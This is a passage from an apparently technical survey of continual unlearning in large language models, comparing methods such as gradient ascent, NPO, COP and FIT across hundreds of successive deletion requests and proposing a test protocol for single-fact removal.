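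Small side effects can accumulate in the same way. If each of 300 deletions raises the loss on an unrelated text by 0.01, the total rise is 3, and the text becomes 20 times less likely. If the effects have random signs, the typical total is about 0.17. Requests with similar wording are more likely to have effects with the same sign. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that the first of two related requests makes the second require a larger weight change. In its experiments, successive deletions damaged the model more than separate deletions that achieved similar forgetting.

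Belieni and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter model five successive unlearning requests from *TOFU*, each with 40 questions. The model's utility fell from 0.60 to 0.16 with gradient ascent, to 0.50 with NPO and to 0.04 with training to refuse. Their remedy, COP, removes from each new update any part that would change the layers' outputs for earlier forget examples. COP raised the final utility to 0.46 with gradient ascent, 0.53 with NPO and 0.47 with refusals. They ran each test with only one random seed.

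COP can also run out of room, because each request can add up to 256 protected directions per layer. A layer with 2,048 input directions could fill up after eight requests. A single question and answer with 15 tokens would add at most 15 directions, so the same layer would have room for at least 136 such requests.

*SoK* (2025), a survey, reports that models often lose much more than 3 percent of their utility per request. Even a 3 percent loss per request would leave only 54 percent of the original utility after 20 requests. The provider could instead return to the original model each time and delete all the requested examples together, but it would then have to keep the data that people asked it to delete. *ICCU* (2026) assumes that providers will collect requests and process them in rounds. It also requires that the order of requests not matter, that new deletions not undo old ones, and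 that general ability not decline.

Performance does not always decline over a few large rounds of deletion. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) stayed close to the retrained model on forgotten *TOFU* answers through five rounds of 80 questions, and kept a decent score on retained ones.

### Hundreds of requests

The closest test to a stream of single-example requests comes from Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*. They taught models 600 invented records, including personal profiles, research papers, code and false rumors, then deleted 300 of them one at a time. Their scores compare a model's recall F with a retrained model's recall F′:

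score = max(0, 1 − |F/F′ − 1|)

A model scores zero if it recalls nothing, or if it recalls at least twice as much as the retrained model. The table gives Llama-3-8B's scores on forgotten and retained records, averaged over five runs. It also gives the model's final accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Method | After 60 requests | After 300 requests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
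| Retrained | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 62.2% | 47.1% |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| PISCES | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 25.6% | 0.0% |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

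Gradient ascent ruined the model by the first checkpoint, and the model's final MMLU score was no better than guessing. Qwen3-14B lasted longer, with scores of 0.62 and 0.68 after 60 requests, but both were zero after 180. A method can therefore look harmless after one deletion and still be unsuitable for routine use. Jang and colleagues used only four successive groups of passages, which were too few to reveal this problem.

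FIT skips text that closely resembles earlier requests, uses gentler methods for text the model is more sensitive to, and updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most to each request. Choosing the method mattered most, and without it the final scores fell to 0.14 and 0.07. Skipping similar text could be risky for Maya Taylor if someone else had already submitted "She is a lawyer in London". FIT therefore still deletes a similar passage if leaving it out would noticeably change the loss on the request.

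The first checkpoint comes after 60 requests, so the results don't show how well any single deletion worked at the time. Xu, Du and colleagues also estimated the intermediate retrained scores by interpolation. Ascent with a retain loss scored almost zero after 60 requests and much better after 300, which may mean that later retain training repaired earlier damage.

Comparisons between methods also depend on who runs them. ALKN, the method from *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, scored 0.62 on retained records after 300 requests in this test. In Belieni and colleagues' experiments, its utility fell to 0.004 after five requests.

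The learning rate matters as much as the number of requests. In Xu, Yue and colleagues' tests on Yi-6B, 100 rounds of gradient ascent at a high rate lowered accuracy to zero, from 79 percent on the forget texts and 66 percent on the retain texts. Six rounds at that rate lowered both to about 36 percent. At a tenth of the rate, 100 rounds lowered them to 17 and 14 percent, and further training on the forget texts restored both accuracies. NPO at the lower rate avoided the damage but left accuracy on the forget texts almost unchanged, at 78 percent. The paper does not give the number of texts per request.

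Direct edits to the weights can accumulate damage too. PISCES, which removes concepts from a model's parameters, did as badly as gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* found that repeated edits with ROME and MEMIT eroded earlier edits and general abilities gradually, then destroyed them abruptly. AlphaEdit kept working through thousands of edits, but those edits replaced answers rather than deleting them. Nobody seems to have tested STAMP, ZeroUnlearn or GROM on hundreds of successive requests to delete one fact each.

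### A test that would settle the claim

A convincing test of single-example content removal could follow these steps:

1. Teach a model one invented fact about each of at least 100 unrelated people, using several differently worded documents per person. Choose facts that are hard to guess, and train a comparison model without any of these people.
2. Fix the method's settings on other people. Then delete each fact separately, starting from the same original model and using one question and answer. Report the number of forget steps and all the retain data.
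3. Give gradient ascent and NPO the same retain data and a range of forget steps, including 10 and 20.
4. Have someone other than the method's developers write a fixed list of reworded, reversed and indirect questions for each fact. Measure the full-answer probability and the rate of leaks in sampled replies, and judge each deletion by its worst question.
5. Check other facts about the same person, similar questions about other people, and general abilities.
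6. Train the unlearned and comparison models further on the same harmless data, including questions worded like the forget question, and repeat the checks.
7. Delete all 100 facts in a row, in several random orders, and repeat the checks after 1, 10 and 100 deletions.

A separate deletion would count as a failure if, for any question, the model revealed the fact clearly more often than the comparison model did. If none of 100 separate deletions failed, the true failure rate would probably be below 3 percent. If five failed, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 2 to 11 percent.
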